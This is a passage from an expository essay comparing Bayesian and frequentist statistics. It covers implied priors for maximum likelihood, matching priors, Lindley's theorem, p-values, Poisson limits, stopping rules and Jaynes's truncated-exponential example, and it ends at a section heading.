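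The following table shows the posterior mode after 7 successes in 10 trials, with the figures from the log-odds scale converted back to probabilities.

| Prior | Mode on the θ scale | Mode on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in θ | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Flat in log-odds | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Jeffreys | 0.722 | 0.682 |

One drawback of the Jeffreys prior is that the exact match with maximum likelihood is lost on both scales. The prior also depends on the experiment. Suppose the researcher had planned to continue until the seventh success, which came on the tenth trial. The likelihood is still proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, but the Fisher information is now 7/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the posterior mean falls from 0.682 to 0.667. It is hard to see why someone's opinion about θ before seeing any data should depend on when they plan to stop. Hartigan adds that Jeffreys himself advised against the prior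 in regression problems. It is mainly useful with a single parameter, where the coverage of its one-sided credible intervals is unusually close to the stated level.

The mode can also be made independent of scale. Okudo and Yano (2023) explain in *Matching prior pairs connecting Maximum A Posteriori estimation and posterior expectation* that Druilhet and Marin proposed dividing the posterior density by the Jeffreys prior before finding the peak. The Jacobian cancels, so the result is the same on every scale. If the researcher also started from the Jeffreys prior, the division leaves only the likelihood, and the estimate is 0.70.

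Someone who thinks frequentists have a hidden prior could therefore say that they use the Jeffreys prior and this corrected mode, but the same argument works for every prior that is positive everywhere. Dividing any posterior by its prior leaves the likelihood, up to a constant, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is always the value whose density the data raise by the largest factor. On this reading, we can't infer from the use of maximum likelihood which of these priors the frequentist holds.

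### The loss behind the mode

The usual Bayesian argument for reporting the mode uses a loss of 0 if the estimate is within some small distance h of the true value, and 1 otherwise. To minimise the expected loss, a Bayesian reports the centre of the window of width 2h that contains the most posterior probability.

With a flat prior and 7 successes in 10 trials, the best estimate is 0.674 for h = 0.2 and 0.694 for h = 0.1. It approaches the mode, 0.70, as h shrinks. After 10 failures in 10 trials, the best window for h = 0.1 runs from 0 to 0.2, so the best estimate is its midpoint, 0.1. The mode, 0, is the best estimate only in the limit as h goes to 0.

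Few real decisions have losses like this. If a clinic orders supplies based on an estimated success rate, an error of 0.02 is much better than one of 0.5, but a loss with h = 0.01 is the same for both. Shaw calls the version of this loss for choosing between hypotheses "hard to defend as being realistic".

Even the limiting argument has a gap. Bassett and Deride (2016) found this gap in several textbooks and described it in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*. They constructed a posterior density with a sharp peak of height 1 at θ = 0 and a flat-topped bump at each of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The bump at n has a height of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a width of about 1/2ⁿ. The mode is 0, because no bump is quite as high as the peak. But the peak is so steep that a narrow window can contain more probability when centred on a bump. A window of width 1/64 contains 1.43% of the probability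 when centred on the peak and about 1.54% when centred on the bump at 6. For narrower windows, centring on some bump further out always captures more probability than centring on the peak, so the Bayes estimates never approach 0.

Bassett and Deride also gave a condition that rules this out. For some height, the values of θ with a higher posterior density must form a bounded set that contains a small interval (or, with several parameters, a small ball). Any sequence of all-or-nothing estimates with h shrinking to 0 then has a limit point, and every limit point is a mode. Their example fails the condition because infinitely many bumps rise above any height below 1 and nothing rises above 1, so the set is always either unbounded or empty. A single-peaked density, which never rises as one moves away from its peak, always meets the condition. The posteriors in the coin-like examples here are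 single-peaked, so the gap doesn't affect them.

### Other priors with the same estimate

A defender of the flat prior can sometimes find a more natural loss than the all-or-nothing one. For a success probability θ, one such loss is the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), which penalizes errors of a given size more heavily when θ is near 0 or 1. Under this loss, the flat prior gives x/n as the best estimate after x successes in n trials, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Because the flat prior between 0 and 1 is proper, this estimate is a Bayes rule in the full sense.

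The same calculation shows why the match doesn't identify the prior. The expected loss multiplies the loss by the prior, so dividing the loss by θ(1 − θ) has the same effect as dividing the prior by it. A Bayesian with ordinary squared error and a prior flat in the log-odds would therefore also report x/n. (If the trials are all successes or all failures, that posterior is improper, but x/n is still the only estimate with a finite expected loss.) These two Bayesians have different beliefs about θ and different losses, but we can't tell them apart from their estimates.

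Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved a more general result for measurements with normal noise. The posterior mean under any prior minimises a squared error plus some penalty, as a posterior mode does. The penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior, so the same estimate can also be read as the posterior mode under a different prior.

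The two priors can be very different. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a Bayesian is certain that θ is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. After an observation y, the posterior mean is tanh(y), which is 0.76 for y = 1. A second Bayesian has a smooth prior over the whole range from −1 to 1, with a density at the ends about 82% of its height at 0. For a suitable prior of this shape, the posterior mode is also tanh(y) for every y. The two Bayesians then always report the same estimate, even though the first rules out all the values that the second thinks most likely.

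The converse of Gribonval's theorem holds only for certain penalties. The lasso, for instance, cannot be a posterior mean under normal noise, because it returns exactly 0 for a range of observations, whereas a posterior mean keeps changing with the data unless the prior puts all its probability on one value. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, extended the theorem to problems in which the data are noisy linear combinations of the unknowns. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, extended it to some other kinds of noise, including a variant of Poisson noise.

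Seeing which penalty someone uses at several noise levels can help distinguish a Bayesian who reports the mode from one who reports the mean. A Bayesian who reports the mode keeps the same penalty when the noise changes, since the prior stays the same. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proved that a Bayesian who reports the mean cannot do this if the prior is confined to a bounded region and is not a single point. With the two-point prior, reusing the penalty for a noise variance of 2 when the variance is 3 raises the mean squared error by about 0.0026. This increase would be hard to notice in practice, and it disappears for normal priors, where one quadratic penalty works at every noise level.

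When the noise isn't normal, similar results hold approximately in large samples. Okudo and Yano derived a condition under which the posterior mean from one prior agrees with the posterior mode from another, up to errors smaller than order 1/n. In one dimension, they could always construct such a pair of priors. If the prior used for the mode is flat, the posterior mean from the other prior nearly equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a success probability, that other prior is again the one that is flat in the log-odds.

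With several parameters there may be no partner, for the same reason that Hartigan often found no "maximum likelihood prior". To bring the Bayes estimate close enough to maximum likelihood, the logarithm of the prior must have a particular slope at each point, in the direction of each parameter. With one parameter, we can always add up the slopes to recover the prior. With two, the slopes must also fit together into a single surface, so that walking around any closed loop brings us back to the height where we started. If qᵢ is the required slope in the direction of θᵢ, this means

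∂qᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂qⱼ/∂θᵢ

for every pair of parameters. Hartigan's example of a failure is a mixture in which each observation comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 or from another with variance σ², where both σ² and the mixing probability are unknown. The condition does hold for many standard models, including the exponential families, a large group that contains the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions.

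These results use Kullback–Leibler loss. Swapping the two distributions in that loss makes the maximum likelihood prior the Jeffreys prior, which always satisfies the condition. The "hidden prior" for a success probability can therefore be flat in θ, flat in the log-odds or the Jeffreys prior, depending on the summary and the loss. Anyone who claims that a frequentist has one particular prior needs a further reason for choosing among them.

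### Priors found afterwards

Even if there were only one matching prior, someone would still have to find it, and usually the estimate came first. Jacob Steinhardt made this point on the rationality forum LessWrong, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He compares Bayes rules to local optima, because no other rule is better everywhere but some are still very bad. For example, a researcher who ignores the data and always reports a success probability of 0.5 has an admissible rule under squared error, because no other rule can do as well when θ is 0.5. Wald's theorem gives no guidance on which Bayes rule to use. Steinhardt thinks frequentist criteria do, and that where a good frequentist method matches a Bayesian one, the frequentist told him "how to pick a prior I would be happy with".

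*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later post on the same forum, gives two examples. The first is least squares, which is unbiased, so a proper prior can only approximate it. The usual argument for least squares is the Gauss–Markov theorem, which shows that it has the smallest variance among unbiased estimators that are linear in the data. The proof uses no prior. The second is the Cox model, which medical researchers use to estimate how a treatment changes the death rate without specifying how that rate varies over time. The model has a Bayesian derivation, but according to the post it uses a very diffuse prior over all possible histories of the death rate. The author doubts that anyone would have arrived at this prior without already knowing the method.

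The post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, who had answered Steinhardt in a comment. Yudkowsky thinks the point of Bayesianism is to provide "a coherent background epistemology". On this view, if a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why, even if nobody used Bayesian reasoning to find it. A builder's rule of thumb can likewise be older than the physics that explains it. But a prior that reproduces the method's estimates isn't enough to explain why it works, because some prior will also reproduce the bad rule that always reports 0.5.

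A more modest Bayesian reply is that the implied prior makes it easier to see what a method assumes. A commenter who defended least squares said they would suspect a mistake in the data or the code if a coefficient were estimated at a trillion. Their beliefs are therefore closer to a wide proper prior than to a flat one. In the earlier choice between 0.5 and 0.8, a researcher might insist on 10 successes out of 10 before choosing 0.8. With equal losses, that makes sense only if their prior probability that the true value was 0.8 lay between 0.9% and 3.5%, and they may not have realised how strict they were being.

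Steinhardt doubts that priors make assumptions so clear. It can be hard to work out what a complicated prior implies, and the assumption that nature drew θ from it is rarely true. He argues that frequentist guarantees can be just as explicit, since they typically state an assumption about the model and a limit on the error.

Minimax estimation, one of the criteria Steinhardt favours, is a good test of both positions. A minimax rule has the smallest possible worst-case risk. For a success probability under squared error, it is

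(x + √n/2)/(n + √n),

which gives 0.652 after 7 successes in 10 trials. This is the posterior mean under a prior centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.245 for 10 trials and 0.088 for 1,000. The prior can't be anyone's opinion about θ, because it becomes more confident as the researcher plans more trials. As an account of what the statistician believes, it fails.

The match is still informative about the method. With 1,000 trials, the implied prior is concentrated near 0.5, and the minimax rule has a lower risk than maximum likelihood only if θ is between about 0.38 and 0.62. The rule is therefore a poor choice for studying a rare side effect, and checking the implied prior is a quick way to see this. A frequentist could reach the same conclusion without a prior by plotting the risks of the two rules against θ.

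## When do the two kinds of interval give the same numbers?

The posterior mode is the point where the posterior peaks, but an interval also depends on how the probability spreads out on either side. A flat prior can therefore reproduce every maximum-likelihood estimate and still give intervals that differ from the confidence intervals. For the 25 readings, however, both intervals ran from 0.04 to 3.96. This match is easy to see with the normal curve, but it also occurs in a much larger group of models.

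### Shifting and stretching

In a location model, changing θ shifts the distribution of the estimate X without altering its shape. The error X − θ therefore has the same distribution for every θ, and statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. Let f be the density of the error and F(e) the probability of an error of e or less. If the true value is θ, the chance of an estimate at or below the observed x is F(x − θ). A frequentist's 97.5% upper limit is the θ that makes this chance 0.025.

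A Bayesian with a flat prior has a posterior density of f(x − t) at each value t. The posterior probability above θ is

∫ f(x − t) dt from θ to ∞ = ∫ f(e) de from −∞ to x − θ = F(x − θ).

The Bayesian's upper limit therefore solves the same equation as the frequentist's, and so does every other one-sided limit, at every level.

The two intervals can agree even when the errors are not symmetrical. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, gives the example of the extreme value distribution, which has a long upper tail and is often used to model things like the highest flood of the year. If an estimate of 2 has errors x with this distribution, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), both methods give a 95% interval from −1.68 to 3.31. The interval reaches further below the estimate than above it because such an estimate is more likely to be far too high than far too low.

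The match also doesn't require a sufficient statistic. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, considered several readings from any location model. The differences between the readings have a distribution that doesn't depend on θ, so we can treat them as fixed. Among samples with the same differences, the flat-prior limits have exactly the stated coverage, so they also have it across all samples.

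The flat-prior interval matches one confidence procedure, but there may be others with the same coverage. In Fisher's Cauchy example, where the average of many crossings is no more precise than a single crossing, the interval "the average of 100 crossings plus or minus 12.7" covers the centre 95% of the time. The flat-prior interval has the same coverage but typically extends only about 0.28 on each side. A frequentist would prefer the shorter interval, but coverage alone doesn't rule out the longer one.

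In a scale model, changing the parameter stretches the distribution instead of shifting it. Suppose a machine fails after 10 hours and its failure time has an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ. The failure time divided by θ is a pivot. It lies between 0.0253 and 3.689 with probability 0.95, so the 95% confidence interval for θ runs from 2.7 to 395 hours.

Taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference, so this is a location model for log θ. The matching prior is flat in log θ, or proportional to 1/θ on the original scale, and it gives the same interval, from 2.7 to 395 hours. A prior flat in θ itself gives no interval, because the posterior density is then proportional to e^(−10/θ)/θ, which falls so slowly for large θ that its integral is infinite. A prior flat in the failure rate, 1/θ, gives a different interval, from 1.8 to 41 hours.

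Many real problems combine shifting and stretching. Suppose the researcher with 25 readings has to estimate the standard deviation σ from the data, and the estimate is 5. The usual confidence interval, which uses the t distribution to allow for the error in this estimate, runs from −0.06 to 4.06. A Bayesian gets the same interval from a prior that is flat in the mean and in log σ. A prior flat in σ instead of log σ gives a slightly wider interval, from −0.11 to 4.11. *Fiducial inference then and now* (2020) derives the match for location-scale models, whatever the shape of the errors.

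Bayarri and Berger describe these as cases of a wider rule. If transforming the data has the same effect as transforming the parameters, objective Bayesian intervals based on a standard prior, the right-Haar prior, are the same as frequentist intervals. In the examples above, the right-Haar prior is flat in the location and in the logarithm of the scale.

### Lindley's theorem

Lindley (1958), in *Fiducial Distributions and Bayes' Theorem*, asked which other models have this property. He started from Fisher's fiducial method. Let F(x | θ) be the probability of observing x or less, and suppose that for a given x it falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as θ increases. Then 1 − F(x | θ) has the form of a cumulative probability distribution for θ. Its quantiles are the one-sided confidence limits at every level, and statisticians now usually call it a confidence distribution.

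Lindley proved that this distribution is a posterior, for some prior, only if rescaling x and θ can turn the model into a location model. The prior must then be flat in the rescaled parameter. The exponential failure times meet this condition because taking logarithms of x and θ gives a location model.

Fraser gives a short argument for the theorem. The confidence distribution has density −∂F/∂θ. With a prior π(θ), the posterior density is π(θ) · (∂F/∂x)/m(x), where m(x) makes the total 1. If the two are equal,

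−(∂F/∂θ)/(∂F/∂x) = π(θ)/m(x).

The left-hand side is dx/dθ, the rate at which x must change to keep F constant when θ changes. So m(x) dx = π(θ) dθ as long as F stays constant. Let u be the integral of m(x) and τ the integral of π(θ). Then u and τ change by the same amount when F is constant, so F depends only on u − τ, which makes τ a location parameter for u.

For a model that fails the condition, take a normal observation whose variance equals its mean θ, which is a common approximation for large counts. A little calculus gives

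dx/dθ = ½(1 + x/θ).

This expression does not split into one factor for x and another for θ. A Bayesian who wanted to match the confidence limits would need a different prior for each x, so no ordinary prior can reproduce them.

Lindley's second result concerns models in which a single sufficient statistic summarises a sample of any size. Suppose someone calculates a confidence distribution from one sample and uses it as the prior for a second. Ideally, the answer would be the same as from the pooled data, but Lindley showed that under the fiducial argument the two differ unless the model meets his condition. He took this as an objection to Fisher. Fraser replies that the theorem is equally an objection to Bayesian posteriors, because outside location models their probabilities are not confidence levels.

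The theorem is strict in requiring one prior to match at every level and for every x. It also assumes smooth distributions, as *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) points out. Other kinds of match are possible with discrete data or with a single type of limit.

### One-sided p-values

A p-value is the chance of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis under test is true. Suppose the researcher with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1 wants to test whether θ is 0 or less. The p-value is the chance of an estimate of 2 or more when θ is 0, which is 0.023. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is 0 or less is also 0.023. This is the identity for location models again, applied to one value of θ:

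P(X ≥ x | θ = 0) = ∫ f(e) de from x to ∞ = P(θ ≤ 0 | x).

In a location model, anyone who misreads a one-sided p-value as the probability of the hypothesis is reporting a flat-prior posterior probability. *Simple Methods for Estimating Confidence Levels, or Tentative Probabilities, for Hypotheses* (Wood, 2018) recommends reporting this posterior probability openly. In Wood's example, two samples of 10 differ by 0.3 on average, with a two-sided p-value of 0.673. Half of that p-value, about 34%, is the "tentative probability" that the population with the higher sample average has the lower mean. With 400 in each sample and the same difference, the p-value is 0.004 and the probability is 0.2%. Wood calls these probabilities tentative because they depend on the flat prior.

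Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, studied other priors that have a single peak and are symmetrical around 0, so that neither hypothesis has an advantage. They also assumed that the errors are symmetrical and that a larger estimate always favours larger values of θ. They proved that, for a positive estimate, the p-value is the lower limit of the posterior probabilities that such priors can give.

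For an estimate of 2, a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a probability of 0.079 that θ is 0 or less. With a standard deviation of 10, the probability is 0.0233, just above the p-value of 0.0228. Wider priors bring the probability closer to the p-value but never below it. The p-value is therefore the lower limit of the Bayesian answers, the one least favourable to the hypothesis that θ is 0 or less.

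This depends on which priors one allows. A symmetrical prior that puts half its probability at −2 and half at 2 gives only 0.0003. If the only restriction is that each hypothesis gets half the prior probability, the answer can be as close to 0 as one likes. Casella and Berger considered this last group of priors too broad to be of practical interest.

The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Cauchy errors break the assumption about larger estimates, because an extreme reading is weak evidence of where the centre is. A Cauchy estimate of 1 has a p-value of 0.250, but a prior spread evenly from −2.9 to 2.9 gives a posterior probability of 0.222, so the p-value is inside the range of Bayesian answers rather than at its edge. The two approaches can disagree badly when the hypothesis is that θ has one exact value.

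### Counts and successes

Suppose a detector records 3 events and the count has a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the standard model for independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The classical 95% upper limit is 7.75, the value of μ at which the chance of 3 or fewer events is 5%. The lower limit is 0.82, the value of μ at which the chance of 3 or more events is 5%. Together they form a central 90% interval.

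| Method | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.82 | 7.75 |
| Prior flat in μ | 1.37 | 7.75 |
| Prior proportional to 1/μ | 0.82 | 6.30 |
| Jeffreys prior, 1/√μ | 1.08 | 7.03 |

The flat prior matches the upper limit and the prior 1/μ matches the lower limit, so no single prior in the table matches both. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows the match for upper limits by integrating by parts and suggests it is a coincidence. *Neutrino emission upper limits with maximum likelihood estimators* (2020) adds that the location argument can't explain the match, because μ is not a location parameter.

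But there is a simple explanation. Imagine events that arrive at random at an average rate of one per hour, so that the number of events in μ hours has mean μ. There are at most 3 events in that time exactly when the fourth event comes later than μ. The waiting time for the fourth event has density t³e^(−t)/6, and therefore

P(3 events or fewer | μ) = ∫ t³e^(−t)/6 dt from μ to ∞.

The flat-prior posterior after 3 events has the same density, μ³e^(−μ)/6, so the right-hand side is also the posterior probability above μ. The lower limit involves the third event instead, because there are at least 3 events when the third one arrives by μ. Its waiting time has density t²e^(−t)/2, which is the posterior density under the prior 1/μ.

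The split arises because the classical calculation includes the result "exactly 3" in both "3 or fewer" and "3 or more". With continuous data this would make no difference, since any exact value has probability 0.

For the same reason, the coverage of the classical limits is usually above the stated level. The upper limit is 3.0 after no events and 4.7 after one. If μ is 3.5, the limit is too low only when there are no events, which happens 3% of the time, so the coverage is 97%. If μ is 2, the limit is never too low, so the coverage is 100%.

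The match for upper limits is also fragile. According to the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference for particle physicists, it holds when there is no background, meaning events from sources other than the one under study. Suppose the expected background is 1 event and the detector records no events. The classical upper limit for the signal falls from 3.0 to 2.0, because the absence of background events counts as further evidence of a low total. The flat-prior limit remains 3.0, because when no events are recorded, the background only multiplies the likelihood by a constant.

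Success probabilities show a similar split. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93. Duke University's *Interval Estimates* derives the limits of such intervals as quantiles of two different beta distributions. Here, the density for the lower limit is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)³, and the density for the upper limit to θ⁷(1 − θ)². Multiplying the likelihood, θ⁷(1 − θ)³, by the prior 1/θ gives the first expression, and multiplying it by the prior 1/(1 − θ) gives the second. A flat prior gives neither, and its 95% interval, from 0.39 to 0.89, lies inside the exact one.

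A Bayesian might respond that exact limits are too cautious, and that coverage close to 95% is good enough. Bayarri and Berger discuss intervals from the Jeffreys prior for 50 trials, slightly modified for samples with no successes or no failures. The coverage of these intervals rises and falls as θ changes, dropping to 88.4% at θ = 0.049, but its average over nearby values of θ is always close to 95%. This satisfies Bayarri and Berger, who judge a rule by its use on many different problems, but not someone who insists on 95% coverage at every θ.

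### Large samples

Most of these differences shrink with more data. With 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the exact interval, the flat-prior interval and the usual approximation (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) all run from about 0.67 to 0.73.

In a large sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is nearly normally distributed around the true θ. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior is then nearly normal around θ̂, with the same standard deviation. The two kinds of interval are therefore nearly the same, and for the 25 readings they were identical. The prior has little effect on the interval for the same reason that it hardly moves the mode.

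The usual version of the theorem requires the model to be correct, to have a fixed number of parameters, and to give different distributions of the data for different parameter values. The true value must not lie on the boundary of the possible values. The log likelihood must be smooth enough to look like a parabola near its peak, and the prior density must be continuous and positive around the true value.

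In *Coverage Inducing Priors in Nonstandard Inference Problems*, Müller and Norets (2016) list economic and statistical problems in which the equivalence fails, such as estimating the date of a sudden change in a time series, or estimating how persistent a series is when the effects of a shock barely fade. In some models the data can only narrow the parameter down to a range, so more data of the same kind will not make the prior irrelevant.

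Even a large number of trials can carry little information when successes are rare. Three successes in 10,000 trials carry about as much information as three Poisson events, so the limits for the expected number of successes are close to those in the table above. The flat prior and the prior 1/θ still give noticeably different lower limits.

### Choosing a prior for its coverage

The theorem holds for any well-behaved prior, so it gives no reason to choose one over another, but the size of the remaining error in coverage does. For most smooth priors, the coverage of a 95% upper limit from the posterior differs from 95% by an amount of order 1/√n. Welch and Peers showed that the Jeffreys prior reduces this error to order 1/n in models with one parameter.

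Their argument starts from the posterior probability below the true θ. Over repeated samples, a perfectly matching prior would make this probability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Welch and Peers converted it to the corresponding point z on a standard normal curve, so that perfect matching would give z a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Write I(θ) for the Fisher information in one observation and g(θ) for the log prior. To order 1/√n, z is normal with variance 1 and mean

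(1/√n) · [I′(θ)/(2I(θ)^(3/2)) − g′(θ)/I(θ)^(1/2)].

The mean is 0 if g′ = I′/(2I). Integrating gives g = ½ log I plus a constant, so the prior is proportional to √I, which is the Jeffreys prior.

For the exponential failure times, the Jeffreys prior is 1/θ and gives exact coverage. With a prior flat in θ, a 95% upper limit for the mean covers the true value 97.8% of the time after 10 failures, 96.0% after 100 and 95.3% after 1,000. The coverage error falls by a factor of about three each time the sample grows tenfold, as expected for an error of order 1/√n.

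Coverage is less sensitive to a shift in the mean of z when the interval has equal tails. If the mean is slightly different from 0, the interval misses more often on one side and less often on the other, and the two changes cancel to order 1/√n. An interval can therefore have almost exactly 95% coverage even when most of its misses are on one side.

In general no prior can remove the error of order 1/n as well. Welch and Peers found that a prior can do so only if the slope of the log likelihood is equally skewed for every θ. They called the prior a weight function to stress that they were using it only to construct confidence limits and were not giving it a probability interpretation.

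Bitioukov and Krasnikov (2018), in *The relation between frequentist confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals*, went further and asked for an exact match in any smooth model with one parameter. Their "frequentist prior" is

π(θ, x) = −(∂F/∂θ)/f(x | θ),

which is the dx/dθ from Fraser's argument. For a location model it is constant, and for a scale model it is proportional to 1/θ. In other models it generally depends on x, so nobody could write it down before seeing the data, and it isn't a prior in the usual sense.

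To apply the formula to Poisson data, Bitioukov and Krasnikov spread each count evenly over an interval of length 1, so a count of 3 becomes a number between 3 and 4. At 3 their prior is proportional to 1/μ, the prior that matched the lower limit. As the number approaches 4 it becomes flat, like the prior that matched the upper limit. At 3.5 it is ½(1 + 3/μ), which at μ = 3 has the same relative slope as the Jeffreys prior, 1/√μ. This helps explain why the Jeffreys prior works well as a compromise.

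Müller and Norets kept the prior independent of the data and gave up something else. They assumed that θ has finitely many possible values and fixed a confidence level and a type of interval, such as the shortest one that holds 95% of the posterior. Under a mild continuity condition, they proved that some prior gives the resulting credible sets at least 95% coverage at every θ. (The sets may include some values of θ at random, so that small changes in the prior don't cause jumps.)

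The proof resembles one from economics in which prices adjust until no good is in excess demand. Here, prior probabilities adjust instead of prices. If the coverage at some θ is too low, that θ gets more prior weight, which makes the credible sets include it more often. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no further adjustment. Müller and Norets also use this procedure to compute the prior.

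When θ is continuous but bounded, the method can bring the coverage as close to 95% as desired. When θ is unbounded, this may be impossible with a proper prior, and V. M. Joshi had already shown that it is impossible for one-sided intervals. Even when the method works, the prior is specific to one level and one type of set, so a Bayesian might need one prior for 90% intervals and another for 95%. It is hard to see such a prior, like the one behind the minimax rule, as anyone's opinion about θ.

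### Two plans for the same tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the probability of heads, θ, is above one half. If they had planned to toss the coin 12 times, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 9 heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4096 = 0.073. If they had planned to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the chance of at least 9 heads before the third tail. This is the same as the chance of at most 2 tails in the first 11 tosses, which is 67/2048 = 0.033. At the 5% level, the result is significant under the second plan but not under the first.

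The likelihood is 220 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so with a flat prior, the probability that θ is below one half is 378/8192 = 0.046 under either plan.

Each p-value is also a posterior probability, but the matching prior depends on the plan for collecting the data. For the plan of 12 tosses, the prior is 1/θ. For the plan to stop at the third tail, it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is flat in the log-odds.

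Counting experiments behave the same way. If the 3 events came in an experiment of fixed length, the classical limits are 0.82 and 7.75. If the experimenters had planned to stop at the third event, the waiting time would follow a scale model and the classical limits would be 0.82 and 6.30. The prior 1/μ would give the same two limits as this second experiment. *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* makes a similar comparison for four events in one second, where the likelihoods are again proportional and the classical limits again differ.

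This violates the likelihood principle, which states that if two results have proportional likelihoods for the same θ, they support the same conclusions about θ. Bayesians follow the principle automatically if they choose their prior without regard to the plan. In *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, Zech considers violations of the principle a sufficient reason to reject classical limits as a description of uncertainty. In his view, conclusions from the observed events should not depend on the probabilities of events that did not occur.

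Frequentists reply that some plans are misleading, and that a method which ignores the plan can't detect this. Suppose θ is 0, and a researcher recalculates the flat-prior 95% interval after every reading, stopping as soon as it excludes 0. With normal readings and no limit on their number, the interval is certain to exclude 0 eventually. Its coverage at θ = 0 is therefore zero, although its posterior probability is still 95%. With only five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance of wrongly excluding 0 is about 14%.

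A Bayesian with a proper prior has a partial answer. If the values of θ in a series of studies follow the prior, 95% of the credible intervals contain θ whatever the stopping rule. Also, for two fully specified hypotheses, the chance that the data will ever favour the false one by a factor of 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher keeps collecting data. But the 95% guarantee is an average over the prior, and no actual series of studies follows a flat prior on the whole real line. The frequentist's complaint about θ = 0 therefore stands. Someone who thinks θ might be exactly 0 needs a prior that gives this value some probability, and a flat prior gives it none.

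The Jeffreys prior does not avoid the dispute, because it changes with the plan, as it did for the 7 successes in 10 trials. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, it gives a probability of 0.039 that θ is below one half if the plan was 12 tosses, and 0.025 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. The prior can also depend on the measuring instrument. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) compares two instruments for measuring a particle's mass m, and the Jeffreys prior is flat in m if the instrument has normal errors of constant size in m, but proportional to m if it has them in m².

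## Can a 95% confidence interval be known to miss?

A 95% confidence procedure misses θ in 5% of samples, and usually nobody can tell from the data whether a particular interval is one of the misses. Sometimes it is possible to tell, because a procedure with exactly 95% coverage can produce some intervals that contain no possible value of θ and others that are certain to contain θ.

Bayesians have long used such examples against confidence intervals. Frequentists usually reply that someone chose the wrong interval. How good this reply is depends on whether coverage theory would have led a frequentist to a better interval.

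### Failures at 12, 14 and 16 hours

In the 1970s the physicist E. T. Jaynes described a problem from industrial quality control. A chemical protects a device from failure for θ hours. After that, the device lasts for a further random time, exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 hour. Engineers can't observe the chemical, so they have to estimate θ from the failure times. Suppose three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours. Then θ can't be more than 12, because the first device would have failed while still protected.

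A frequentist might start with the average failure time, 14 hours. Devices fail 1 hour after θ on average, so subtracting 1 gives an unbiased estimate of θ. The estimate is 13, which is already impossible. For an interval, let y be the average failure time minus θ. With three devices its density is

(27/2) · y² · e^(−3y),

whatever θ is, so y is a pivot. The shortest range that holds 90% of the probability runs from 0.147 to 1.826. Subtracting these two numbers from 14 gives a 90% confidence interval from 12.17 to 13.85. (Jaynes gave 12.15 to 13.83, apparently because he put the longer arm of the interval on the wrong side of 13. The slip doesn't affect his argument.)

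The whole interval lies above 12, so it certainly misses θ. The procedure still has 90% coverage. It produces an impossible interval whenever the average is more than 1.826 hours after the first failure, which happens in 2.7% of samples.

The Bayesian calculation is easier, and *How long will my machine last?* (2023) goes through it step by step. Each failure time x contributes a factor e^(θ − x) to the likelihood if θ is at most x, and 0 otherwise. The product of the three factors is therefore 0 for any θ above 12. With a flat prior, the posterior density is

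3e^(3(θ − 12)) for θ ≤ 12.

This density rises all the way to 12, so the shortest 90% interval ends there. Its lower end L has 10% of the probability below it, so e^(3(L − 12)) = 0.1 and L = 11.23.

A frequentist can reach the same interval from the first failure time, M. Apart from a constant, the likelihood depends on the data only through M, which makes M a sufficient statistic. M is more than t hours after θ only if all three devices last that long, so

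P(M − θ > t) = (e^(−t))³ = e^(−3t).

This probability is 10% when t is 0.77, so M falls within 0.77 hours after θ in 90% of samples. The 90% confidence interval therefore runs from M − 0.77 to M, which here is 11.23 to 12.

The average, in contrast, depends on features of the data that have no bearing on θ. Failures at 12, 12.1 and 12.3 hours would give a likelihood of the same shape as failures at 12, 14 and 16, but the interval based on the average would run from 10.31 to 11.99.

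In an online discussion of the example, one commenter complained that Jaynes had given the Bayesian the first failure time and the frequentist the average. They thought a careless Bayesian could just as easily have got the bad interval by mechanically multiplying the three likelihoods. Another commenter pointed out that multiplying them gives the good interval, as it does above. A Bayesian doesn't have to find the sufficient statistic, because Bayes' theorem uses the whole likelihood.

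Jaynes had noted that the two sides would agree if the frequentist used the first failure time. He was criticizing the common view that confidence intervals don't need sufficient statistics. The example does show that correct coverage isn't enough to make an interval good.

Besides correct coverage, Neyman wanted a procedure to exclude false values as often as possible. A value 0.3 hours too high appears in 80% of the intervals based on the average, but in only 37% of those based on the first failure. No 90% procedure excludes any false value more often than the one based on the first failure. The interval that Jaynes criticised, which is based on the average, therefore fails Neyman's full criteria.

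### The lost submarine

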